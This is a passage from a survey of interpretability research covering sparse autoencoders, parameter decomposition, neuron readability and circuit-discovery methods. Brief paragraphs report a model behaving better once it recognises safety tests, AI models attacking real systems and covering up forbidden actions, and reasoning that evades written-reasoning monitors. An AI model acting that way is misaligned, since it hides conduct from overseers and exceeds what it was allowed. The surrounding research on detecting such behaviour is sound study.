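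The sparsity rule can also cause an entry to miss some inputs that fit its label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied entries that respond to words beginning with a particular letter. One entry for the letter S failed to activate on "short" because a separate entry for that word encoded its first letter instead. Activating one entry satisfies the sparsity rule better than activating two, so training encourages such exceptions. The label "begins with S" would not alert a researcher to them.

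A bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily remove the remaining error. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that large autoencoders have high error on mostly the same passages as small ones. A linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activations, so the error isn't just random noise.

Two dictionaries trained on the same model can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. In dictionaries of 131,000 entries for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. Autoencoders with the TopK rule varied more between seeds than those with the older penalty. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide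 up the activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the model's features.

Bricken and colleagues had found closer agreement for their Arabic feature. A dictionary from a second model, trained separately on the same text, contained a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original feature. Both findings can be true, because features with a strong and distinctive signal could recur reliably even if most features in a large dictionary don't.

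*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Training the autoencoders took over 20% of the compute used for GPT-3 and about 20 million gigabytes of stored activations. Checking the feature labels takes further work. Bricken and colleagues estimated that using a language model to predict the activity of 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices, though they thought cheaper approximations might be possible.

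### Comparisons with simpler methods

An incomplete dictionary could still be useful, so researchers began to test whether autoencoders helped with practical tasks. A common alternative is the linear probe, a single weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples. To detect harmful requests, for instance, a researcher collects harmful and harmless requests and finds the weights that best separate them.

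*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in two Gemma models and for steering the models, which means changing their activations to change what they write. Putting an instruction in the prompt steered the models best. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders did considerably worse on both tasks.

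*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders in conditions that might favour them, such as very little data, wrong labels, or test examples unlike the training examples. Across 113 datasets, probes based on dictionary entries sometimes beat ordinary methods, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how well probes detect harmful intent in requests, including when it is disguised. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. A probe that used one feature from a learned dictionary couldn't fit the training data well, and probes that used more features fitted it but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. The team had expected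 a probe that used a few readable features to handle unfamiliar examples better.

The team then fitted an ordinary probe to the autoencoder's reconstructions. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests than one fitted to the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed about half the gap, so the choice of data was part of the problem. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

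Some replies attribute the problem to how researchers used the dictionaries. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish entries that respond to a concept from entries that make the model write about it. An entry rarely does both well. When they selected entries by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Descriptions of neurons have the same weakness when they cover only what activates the neuron and not its effect on the output. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines* has since responded directly to *AxBench*.

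In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but argue that their scope is limited. A probe needs labelled examples, so its user must already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and can find concepts nobody thought to test for. Benchmarks that start with a named concept don't measure this advantage, but they do show that an autoencoder is a poor choice when a researcher has a clear target and enough examples.

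### Dividing the weights instead

Even a perfect dictionary would describe only what a layer contains, not how the model computes the next layer from it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that connections calculated from the weights would still include interference from the compressed residual stream. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections that were never used across millions of tokens, because the features they linked were never active together. Attribution graphs, which trace the connections between features on a single prompt, avoid some of these irrelevant connections but must be rebuilt for each prompt.

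Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) describe one version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece measures how far its input points along $v_c$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output, so $v_c$ and $u_c$ act like a neuron's input and output weights. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. The aim is to find pieces so that the model needs only a few for any one input.

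For each input, a small additional network gives every piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, and one with an importance of 0.2 can end up anywhere between 0.2 and 1. Training rewards low importance but requires the model's output to stay the same whatever the random numbers are. A piece therefore counts as unimportant only if weakening it by any amount makes no difference. This is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces at once, because pieces that cancel one another out could pass that test.

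The pieces must also add up to the original weights, so researchers can check directly whether anything is missing. A sparse autoencoder has no comparable guarantee. But the 2025 experiments used toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. An earlier version of the method was even harder to apply to large models, because each piece contained as many numbers as the whole network.

By 2026, researchers had moved on to language models. If other models also break down into as few pieces as Bushnaq and Linsefors report, a map of the weights could be much shorter than a dictionary with a billion entries. The map would still need labels, and an incomplete decomposition could easily miss pieces that few inputs use.

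### How research teams changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measuring progress on a concrete task that can be tried today. It recommends starting with the simplest method, such as a prompt or a probe, and developing something more complicated only if that fails.

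Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in 0% of some safety tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This made the test more informative without requiring a complete account of the model.

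The DeepMind team gives several reasons for its change of direction, and the size of models is one difficulty among them. Models now show behaviours worth studying directly, such as recognising tests, that older models lacked. Work towards complete reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress. Dictionaries have a substantial error that "shows no signs of going away", self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret, and superposition may spread features over several layers. The team adds that modern systems hold long conversations, sample their own text and use tools, which makes their behaviour more complicated than a single prediction.

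The team also blames its own methods. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity, without knowing how small the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful. It learned more from practical tasks. It still considers autoencoders good for discovering unexpected things, such as a model's representation that it knows facts about a person, but concluded that the technique didn't justify so much of the field's effort. Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he thinks the original ambition is probably dead.

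Critics worry that short-term tests will push out research whose value isn't yet visible. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods have overhead that prompting and other black-box methods avoid. If both are judged on the same benchmark, the interpretability work that survives will be whatever scored well, even if it explained little. In a discussion of DeepMind's announcement, one commenter noted that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The DeepMind team hasn't called for an end to work on complete reverse-engineering, which it regards as one bet among several, but it thinks an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

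Leo Gao defended the larger goal a few days after the announcement, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He pointed to circuits that had become simpler and more faithful, including those from OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. He also argued that knowing the mechanism can help researchers distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be hiding its aims. The work he cites is progress, but the sparse models take far more computation than ordinary ones, and the DeepMind team sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough to use on leading models. Cammarata defends full understanding on different grounds and wants researchers to study neurons instead of learned dictionaries.

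Anthropic's team, which had done the most to popularise dictionaries, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

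Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what safety work now needs. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Developers also need to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. On this argument, interpretability becomes more urgent as models become more capable, whether or not their growing number of components makes a complete map impossible.

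## Whether single neurons stay readable in larger models

Researchers trained dictionaries because most neurons in language models seemed unreadable. If more neurons are readable than they thought, researchers could map a model using its own neurons, which are easy to list and leave no reconstruction error. Several groups have measured how readable neurons are, but they disagree about how readability changes as models grow.

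### Measurements from 2023

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and write a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the description was scored on how closely the predictions matched the real values. The team did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by its most generous measure. Scores were lower in larger models, but a low score can mean either that a neuron has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 missed it, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between the two.

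Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, used a much simpler measurement, recording only whether each neuron activated at all. They studied OPT models ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead, meaning they never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the others activated only on particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. Larger models had more dead neurons and more neurons that detect particular tokens, so by this measure part of the network becomes easier to describe as models grow. But a neuron that never activates on one collection could still activate on rarer text.

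In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tested how many neurons it takes to recognise a known feature. They trained linear probes to detect more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, limiting each probe to a fixed number of neurons, sometimes just one. On average, larger models concentrated a feature in fewer neurons. Some features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, some split into finer features, and many showed no clear trend. A probe can show that a neuron's activity predicts a feature, but the same neuron may also respond to other things.

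In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues found that neither larger models nor larger training sets made individual units easier to interpret. They showed people images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. The units were no easier to predict in any other model than in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and they seemed harder to predict in the newest.

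Olah had guessed at a more complicated curve in 2019. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger's account of conversations with him, contains a diagram in which very simple models are readable, stronger ones are confusing because they can't yet form proper concepts, and still stronger ones are readable again. Models that surpass human ability become harder to read because their concepts are unfamiliar to people. Hubinger stressed that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, named after the first dip, calls the diagram a vague intuition and notes that it seems to be about vision models. The diagram also has no units, so almost any measured trend fits somewhere on it.

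### The cat-and-car neuron again

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata withdrew the interpretation of InceptionV1 that he and Olah had made famous in "Zoom In". He now thinks the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Gao Yunyi (2026) reports in *Overturning Everything!*, a Chinese article about the essay, that fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat also activate it. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, lower its activation.

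Cammarata attributes the earlier interpretation partly to the images that researchers generated to find out what a neuron detects, because the method of generating them took shortcuts. InceptionV1 learned from a great many cat and dog photographs, so the generated images acquired whiskers and fur even when the neuron responded to something else. His team made the method follow the path that activations take on real photographs, and also looked at what lowers the activation most. The neuron's response to circles is probably the best evidence for the new interpretation, that it detects V shapes. A V detector would explain that response as well as the responses to cats and cars, whereas someone determined to find a property shared by just cats and cars might well come up with one.

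"Zoom In" gives a second example, a car feature that the next layer spreads over several dog neurons. Cammarata's team traced this circuit again and ablated parts of it. According to Gao, they concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is facing the camera and looks symmetrical. These neurons add the information that the car is seen from the front to the car signal, which then continues to the neurons that classify cars and dogs. If the network had been storing the car in an arbitrary combination of dog neurons, later neurons would need to read that combination, and Cammarata found none that did. He says that he and Olah only ever saw one circuit of this kind, and that he knows of no other published example.

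The new interpretation removes two of the examples that persuaded researchers to accept superposition, but other evidence remains. Sparse autoencoders trained on early layers of InceptionV1 have separated some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the known ones. By Gao's account, however, Cammarata found that an autoencoder's features responded to several times as wide a range of inputs as the original neurons did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from the month after his essay, still gives superposition as a cause of polysemantic neurons.

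### Retraining InceptionV1

The deepest layers of InceptionV1 were the most confusing. According to Gao, the old estimate was that only 5% of neurons in the last layer were readable. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, which let information skip a layer, so each layer has to pass on everything that later layers need. Cammarata thinks this overloaded the later layers and made them harder to read.

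To test this, he compared InceptionV1 with ConvNeXt, a newer design that does have residual connections. DeepTech's *Is AI About to Crack the AI Black Box?* (2026, in Chinese) reports that he used the same training data and a similar number of parameters for both. In ConvNeXt, about 99% of the neurons in the last layer had a fairly clear function. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of residual connections, because the two designs differ in other ways too.

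Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars. If the same holds elsewhere, a larger model will have more neurons to describe, but each description will be narrower without being less clear. This resembles feature splitting in learned dictionaries, except that the model grows instead of the dictionary.

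In a more extreme experiment, he cut the layer that contains the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Nothing can bypass this layer, so all the information had to pass through those ten neurons. According to Gao, all ten were still readable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing about ten detectors for particular orientations, and two responded to circles. Cammarata had expected that, if superposition were correct, unrelated features would share neurons here.

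However, superposition doesn't clearly predict that outcome. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, sharing space helps only when features are rare, and a network short of space drops or merges common ones. Curves and edges appear in nearly every photograph, so a layer that represents thousands of rare objects would be a harder test. The readable last layer of ConvNeXt is better evidence for that case.

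The result for ConvNeXt also seems to conflict with Zimmermann's finding that newer vision models were no easier to understand. But Zimmermann's participants had only a few sample images to go on, whereas Cammarata's team could generate images, examine both ends of a neuron's range and trace its connections. A neuron might be confusing at first but clear after investigation. However, the participants' answers could be marked right or wrong, while deciding whether a neuron has a "fairly clear function" leaves more room for judgement.

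### How one neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata attributes most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one pattern, then during training extends to related patterns, and from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected unrelated patterns.

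In Gao's image example, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers could also respond to other yellow things, then to round things and to animals in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but the flowers and the broccoli have little in common.

In superposition, two features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so a researcher who knows one of the neuron's meanings learns almost nothing about the others. In Cammarata's account, each meaning grew out of another, and a researcher can follow the connections. Neurons with several meanings would then be much less of an obstacle, because researchers could use a neuron's history to look for its other meanings.

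With enough intermediate steps, one can connect almost any two things, so the idea is convincing only where researchers have saved copies of the network during training and can see the meanings appear in the expected order. Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern has held everywhere he looked. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they too had spread to neighbouring meanings. The idea first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper he worked on, before he had observed any neurons during training.

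### Counting the jobs of a neuron in Qwen3-32B

In most current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. In GPT-2 the function $\sigma$ rules out strongly negative activations, but a newer type of neuron multiplies two totals:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector from the residual stream, and $g$ and $u$ are two separate lists of input weights. SiLU behaves much like $\sigma$, so it acts as a gate that opens when $g \cdot x$ is large and positive. If $g \cdot x$ is 4, SiLU gives about 3.9. The activation is 7.9 if $u \cdot x$ is 2, and −7.9 if $u \cdot x$ is −2. The neuron adds its output weights to the stream when the activation is positive and subtracts them when it is negative. The neuron that Shone and Dunlap found for "John" promotes the name only when its activation is negative.

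The two signs can have different meanings, so Cammarata's team counts them separately and calls each one a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, they estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. They report similar results for other models, including Kimi K3.

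Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. If the estimate holds for the whole model, between 65,000 and 130,000 poles would still lack an explanation.

Cammarata warns against treating the percentages as precise, because they depend heavily on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic* activates weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump activates weakly on MAGA hats and people close to him. Someone who includes these weak activations will count more jobs. The percentages also depend on judgments such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one job. In the small samples he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are considered.

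The tool used to count a neuron's functions can also overcount them. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions until the team noticed that it often predicted that the next word would be "boat". The tool didn't show this because it covered only the preceding text. Cammarata included an overall number mainly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the newer 90% figure can't be compared directly because, as DeepTech points out, the two studies used different models, tools and standards. The older study tested whether descriptions could predict a neuron's activations, while the newer one judged how many functions a pole has, and a neuron with one clear main function can still be hard to predict.

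### Descriptions written by AI agents

GPT-4 wrote its descriptions in 2023 from a fixed set of examples. Goodfire now uses AI agents that can run experiments. An agent studies the activations, proposes a function, checks which neurons feed into the one under study and which use its output, then looks for counterexamples. This makes it practical to investigate many more neurons in detail than human researchers could. The agents have also examined up to 100,000 attribution graphs.

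To test a description, the team gives it to a second agent that has no access to the neuron's weights or activations. The agent writes new passages that should activate the neuron, and near misses that are close in meaning but should not. DeepTech reports a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. For the descriptions the team could test this way, 76% of the passages that should activate the neuron did so strongly, and 11% of the near misses also activated it.

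These near misses make the test much harder than one on ordinary text, for the reason Huang and colleagues gave about "2000" and "2001". The 11% rate is therefore stronger evidence than a similar rate on random passages would be, although about a quarter of the passages that should have worked did not.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports more tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. A separate language model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the test used random text for comparison, which made the task easier.

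Their second test asked whether a description contains enough detail to replace the neuron. They ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then inserted activations that a language model had simulated token by token from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test is stricter than detection because the simulation has to match how strongly the neuron activates as well as when, and because the score depends on the effect on the model. In a third test, an agent used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

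The last two tests both favour strong activations, which Oikarinen and Weng had found to be a poor guide to a neuron's overall effect in ResNet-50, an older vision model. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in their language model have most of their effect when the activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If so, describing a neuron's extreme activations covers most of its effect in this model, though it would not in ResNet-50.

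They also traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later neurons respond to it. They grouped these connections into modes, each with its own computational function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

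Describing a neuron's output as well as its input helps with a weakness of earlier descriptions, which covered only the input. For example, an automated description of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, based on when it activates, did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that the output was more consistent. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable, though reading it takes longer.

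### How many neurons a prediction needs

If most neurons hardly matter for a given token, a researcher explaining one prediction can ignore them. Tigges and colleagues tested this by setting the weakest activations to zero for each token. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and removed the other 92.2%. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that would be an increase of 0.058, which would typically make the right token about 6% less probable.

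inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. It also fell with size in the other three families of dense models, which are models without experts. But the number of neurons rose in all four.

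| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Both trends can hold because the number needed is the share multiplied by the total. The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons and the largest about 1.33 million, which is 36 times as many. The share fell to 0.57 of its earlier value, so the number needed grew by

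$$36 \times \frac{0.215}{0.379} \approx 20$$

The number needed would have stayed at 14,000 only if the share had also fallen 36-fold, to about 1%. Between these two models, the number needed grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.84, slightly more slowly than the total.

At one minute per neuron and 40 hours a week, reading the 14,000 neurons behind a single token would take six weeks, and reading 286,000 would take about 2.3 years. A larger model uses a smaller share of its neurons for each token, but fully explaining one of its predictions takes much more work.

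Part of the rise comes from counting neurons across all layers, since the largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and the smallest has 18. The number needed in an average layer rose only about sixfold. The 2.9% limit is also probably stricter for a larger model because its loss is lower. A 2.9% increase in loss is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 but 0.058 for one with a loss of 2, and the larger model may need many neurons just to preserve its last small improvements. The extra neurons are still needed to explain everything the larger model can do.

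The figure that Tigges and colleagues reported for their mixture-of-experts model needs another adjustment. Each layer has one expert that is always on, in addition to the experts it selects, and they left that expert intact without counting its neurons. Counting them raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough for the same loss, which is still a small share but larger than the original 7.8%.

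Neurons in experts may also look more readable than they are because they only receive the tokens that the model sends to their expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective on those tokens, but they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method. Much of the effect therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

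The 23-model study counts how many neurons a prediction needs. Each of the 286,000 neurons could still have a clear meaning, so despite its title, the study doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the 90% figure.

### Groups of neurons that recur

A large number of neurons per token would be less of a problem if the same groups kept returning, because a researcher could explain each group once. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding in advance what they should do. They ran ten million prompts through the model and estimated how much each neuron mattered to the token it predicted:

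$$\text{influence} = \left| h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

$h$ is the neuron's activation and $p(\hat{y})$ is the probability of the model's top prediction. The derivative measures how fast that probability changes with a small change in activation, so multiplying it by $h$ approximates the effect of removing the neuron. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer for each prompt. They connected neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would explain, and used a standard program to find tightly connected groups, which they call communities.

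One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured its effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If a model had given its answer a probability of 100%, a KL divergence of 0.05 would mean that this probability had fallen to 95%, and a divergence of 5 would mean that it had fallen below 1%.

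Removing the six neurons changed the predictions by a median of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", while removing six random neurons hardly changed them. When the researchers kept the six, along with four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, and removed the other neurons in those layers (about 86,000), the median change was 0.053. The neurons seem to be redundant, since removing any one of them barely changes the predictions.

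Shilov and colleagues found thousands of other communities. Nine neurons help the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there", and seven help it copy a filename from earlier in the text. Others take part in addition and multiplication. They also describe related work by Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found 28 neurons in one layer of the same model that add numbers and also answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. These neurons form groups with different periods, much like the frequencies in the small network that learned modular addition.

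The communities still cover only a minority of what the model does. On new prompts, a community of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers in 10.3% of cases, at least four layers in 8.7%, and at least twelve in 3.3%. A community counted as an explanation if removing it changed the prediction substantially and keeping only its neurons in those layers preserved most of the prediction. Shilov and colleagues think the low coverage could mean that most predictions depend on larger or more variable groups, or that the search missed many communities. They left the last two layers out of the search because influence there was spread over more neurons.

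These results give some support to studying neurons directly, because the communities consist of the model's own parts and pass causal tests. But a community accounts only for what happens in particular layers, while the rest of the model keeps running. Even in the example with "an", the other 26 layers remain unexplained.

### What the critics dispute

Other researchers quickly objected to Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* report on several of their objections. Chris Potts of Stanford regarded the essay as little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and worried that the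 essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

Potts's criticism applied better in October than it does now. The essay presented a working hypothesis with preliminary audits, and the November paper added tests that the descriptions could have failed. But those tests cover only neurons in one model, not whole computations.

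Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A label for one neuron is a small part of an explanation of how thousands of neurons produce an answer. Similarly, someone could know exactly when each transistor in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor switches on and still not know how the chip runs *Donkey Kong*. Cammarata expects progress to speed up as researchers label more neurons, because they can use the neurons they understand to work out the ones connected to them. That is plausible for circuits with few connections, but the 23-model study suggests that many predictions in a large model will involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

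Others question whether the results will extend to unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used, and argues that an explanation is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. An explanation should also tell a researcher more than reading the prompt would, testingthewaters argues. The post's suggested tests for descriptions include random gibberish, strange tokens that make models malfunction, system prompts, attempts to bypass safety training, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron could have one clear job in ordinary web text and a different one in such cases. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw a similar problem in BERT, where apparent meanings changed with the source of the sentences.

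Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that the findings are not a complete solution. He still considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If an important variable is represented only by a combination of neurons, as in the monkey recordings that Rigotti and colleagues analysed, researchers could describe every neuron correctly and still miss it.

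## Searching for circuits: cost, backup parts and rival explanations

Even with a good description of every neuron, researchers would have to find out which components work together on a task. They usually do this by disrupting the connections between components and seeing how the output changes. A larger model has many more connections to test, and each test takes more computation.

### Counting the connections

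An attention head can read the output of any head in an earlier layer, because every head adds its output to the residual stream. It reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, and an earlier head may affect only one of these. In an induction circuit, for example, the previous-token head matters mainly for the induction head's keys. Each pair of heads in different layers therefore has three possible connections, which researchers call edges. A model with $L$ layers of $h$ heads has

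$$3h^2 \cdot \frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

of them. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers and 144 pairs of heads for each, which makes 28,512 edges. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 38.8 million. It has 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small but about 1,360 times as many edges. Llama 3 70B has these dimensions, although groups of eight heads share their keys and values, which reduces the number to about 16 million.

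Testing an edge takes at least one run of the model, and a run of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 565 times as much computation as a run of GPT-2 small. Testing all 38.8 million edges in the larger model would take about 770,000 times as much computation as testing all the edges in GPT-2 small. Testing every circuit is infeasible even in GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads can form about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets.

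### Removing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). A researcher first chooses a task and two sets of prompts. In one example, the first set includes prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. In the second set, the starting year ends in 01, so almost any ending makes sense.

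ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the activation that passes along the edge with the one from the second set of prompts. It then measures the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the full model's. If $H$ is what remains of the model $G$ so far, ACDC permanently removes an edge $e$ when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

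where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, a count that also includes the MLP layers. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. ACDC saves a lot of work, but a person still has to choose the task and explain what the remaining components do.

ACDC's results also depend heavily on its settings. On two artificial transformers built to run known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with those from other prompts, but found exactly the right circuit when it replaced them with zeros. It tends to miss heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit. ACDC didn't find these heads when Conmy and colleagues scored circuits by the gap between the two names' logits, and it found them only at very low thresholds when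 they used the KL divergence.

Backup components make the result depend on the order of the tests. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other.

### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching estimates what activation patching would do without carrying out each patch. A researcher runs the model once on each of two prompts and stores the activations. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, then gives the gradient of the output score $M$ with respect to each activation. If patching would change an activation $a$ by $\delta$, the estimated effect is

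$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

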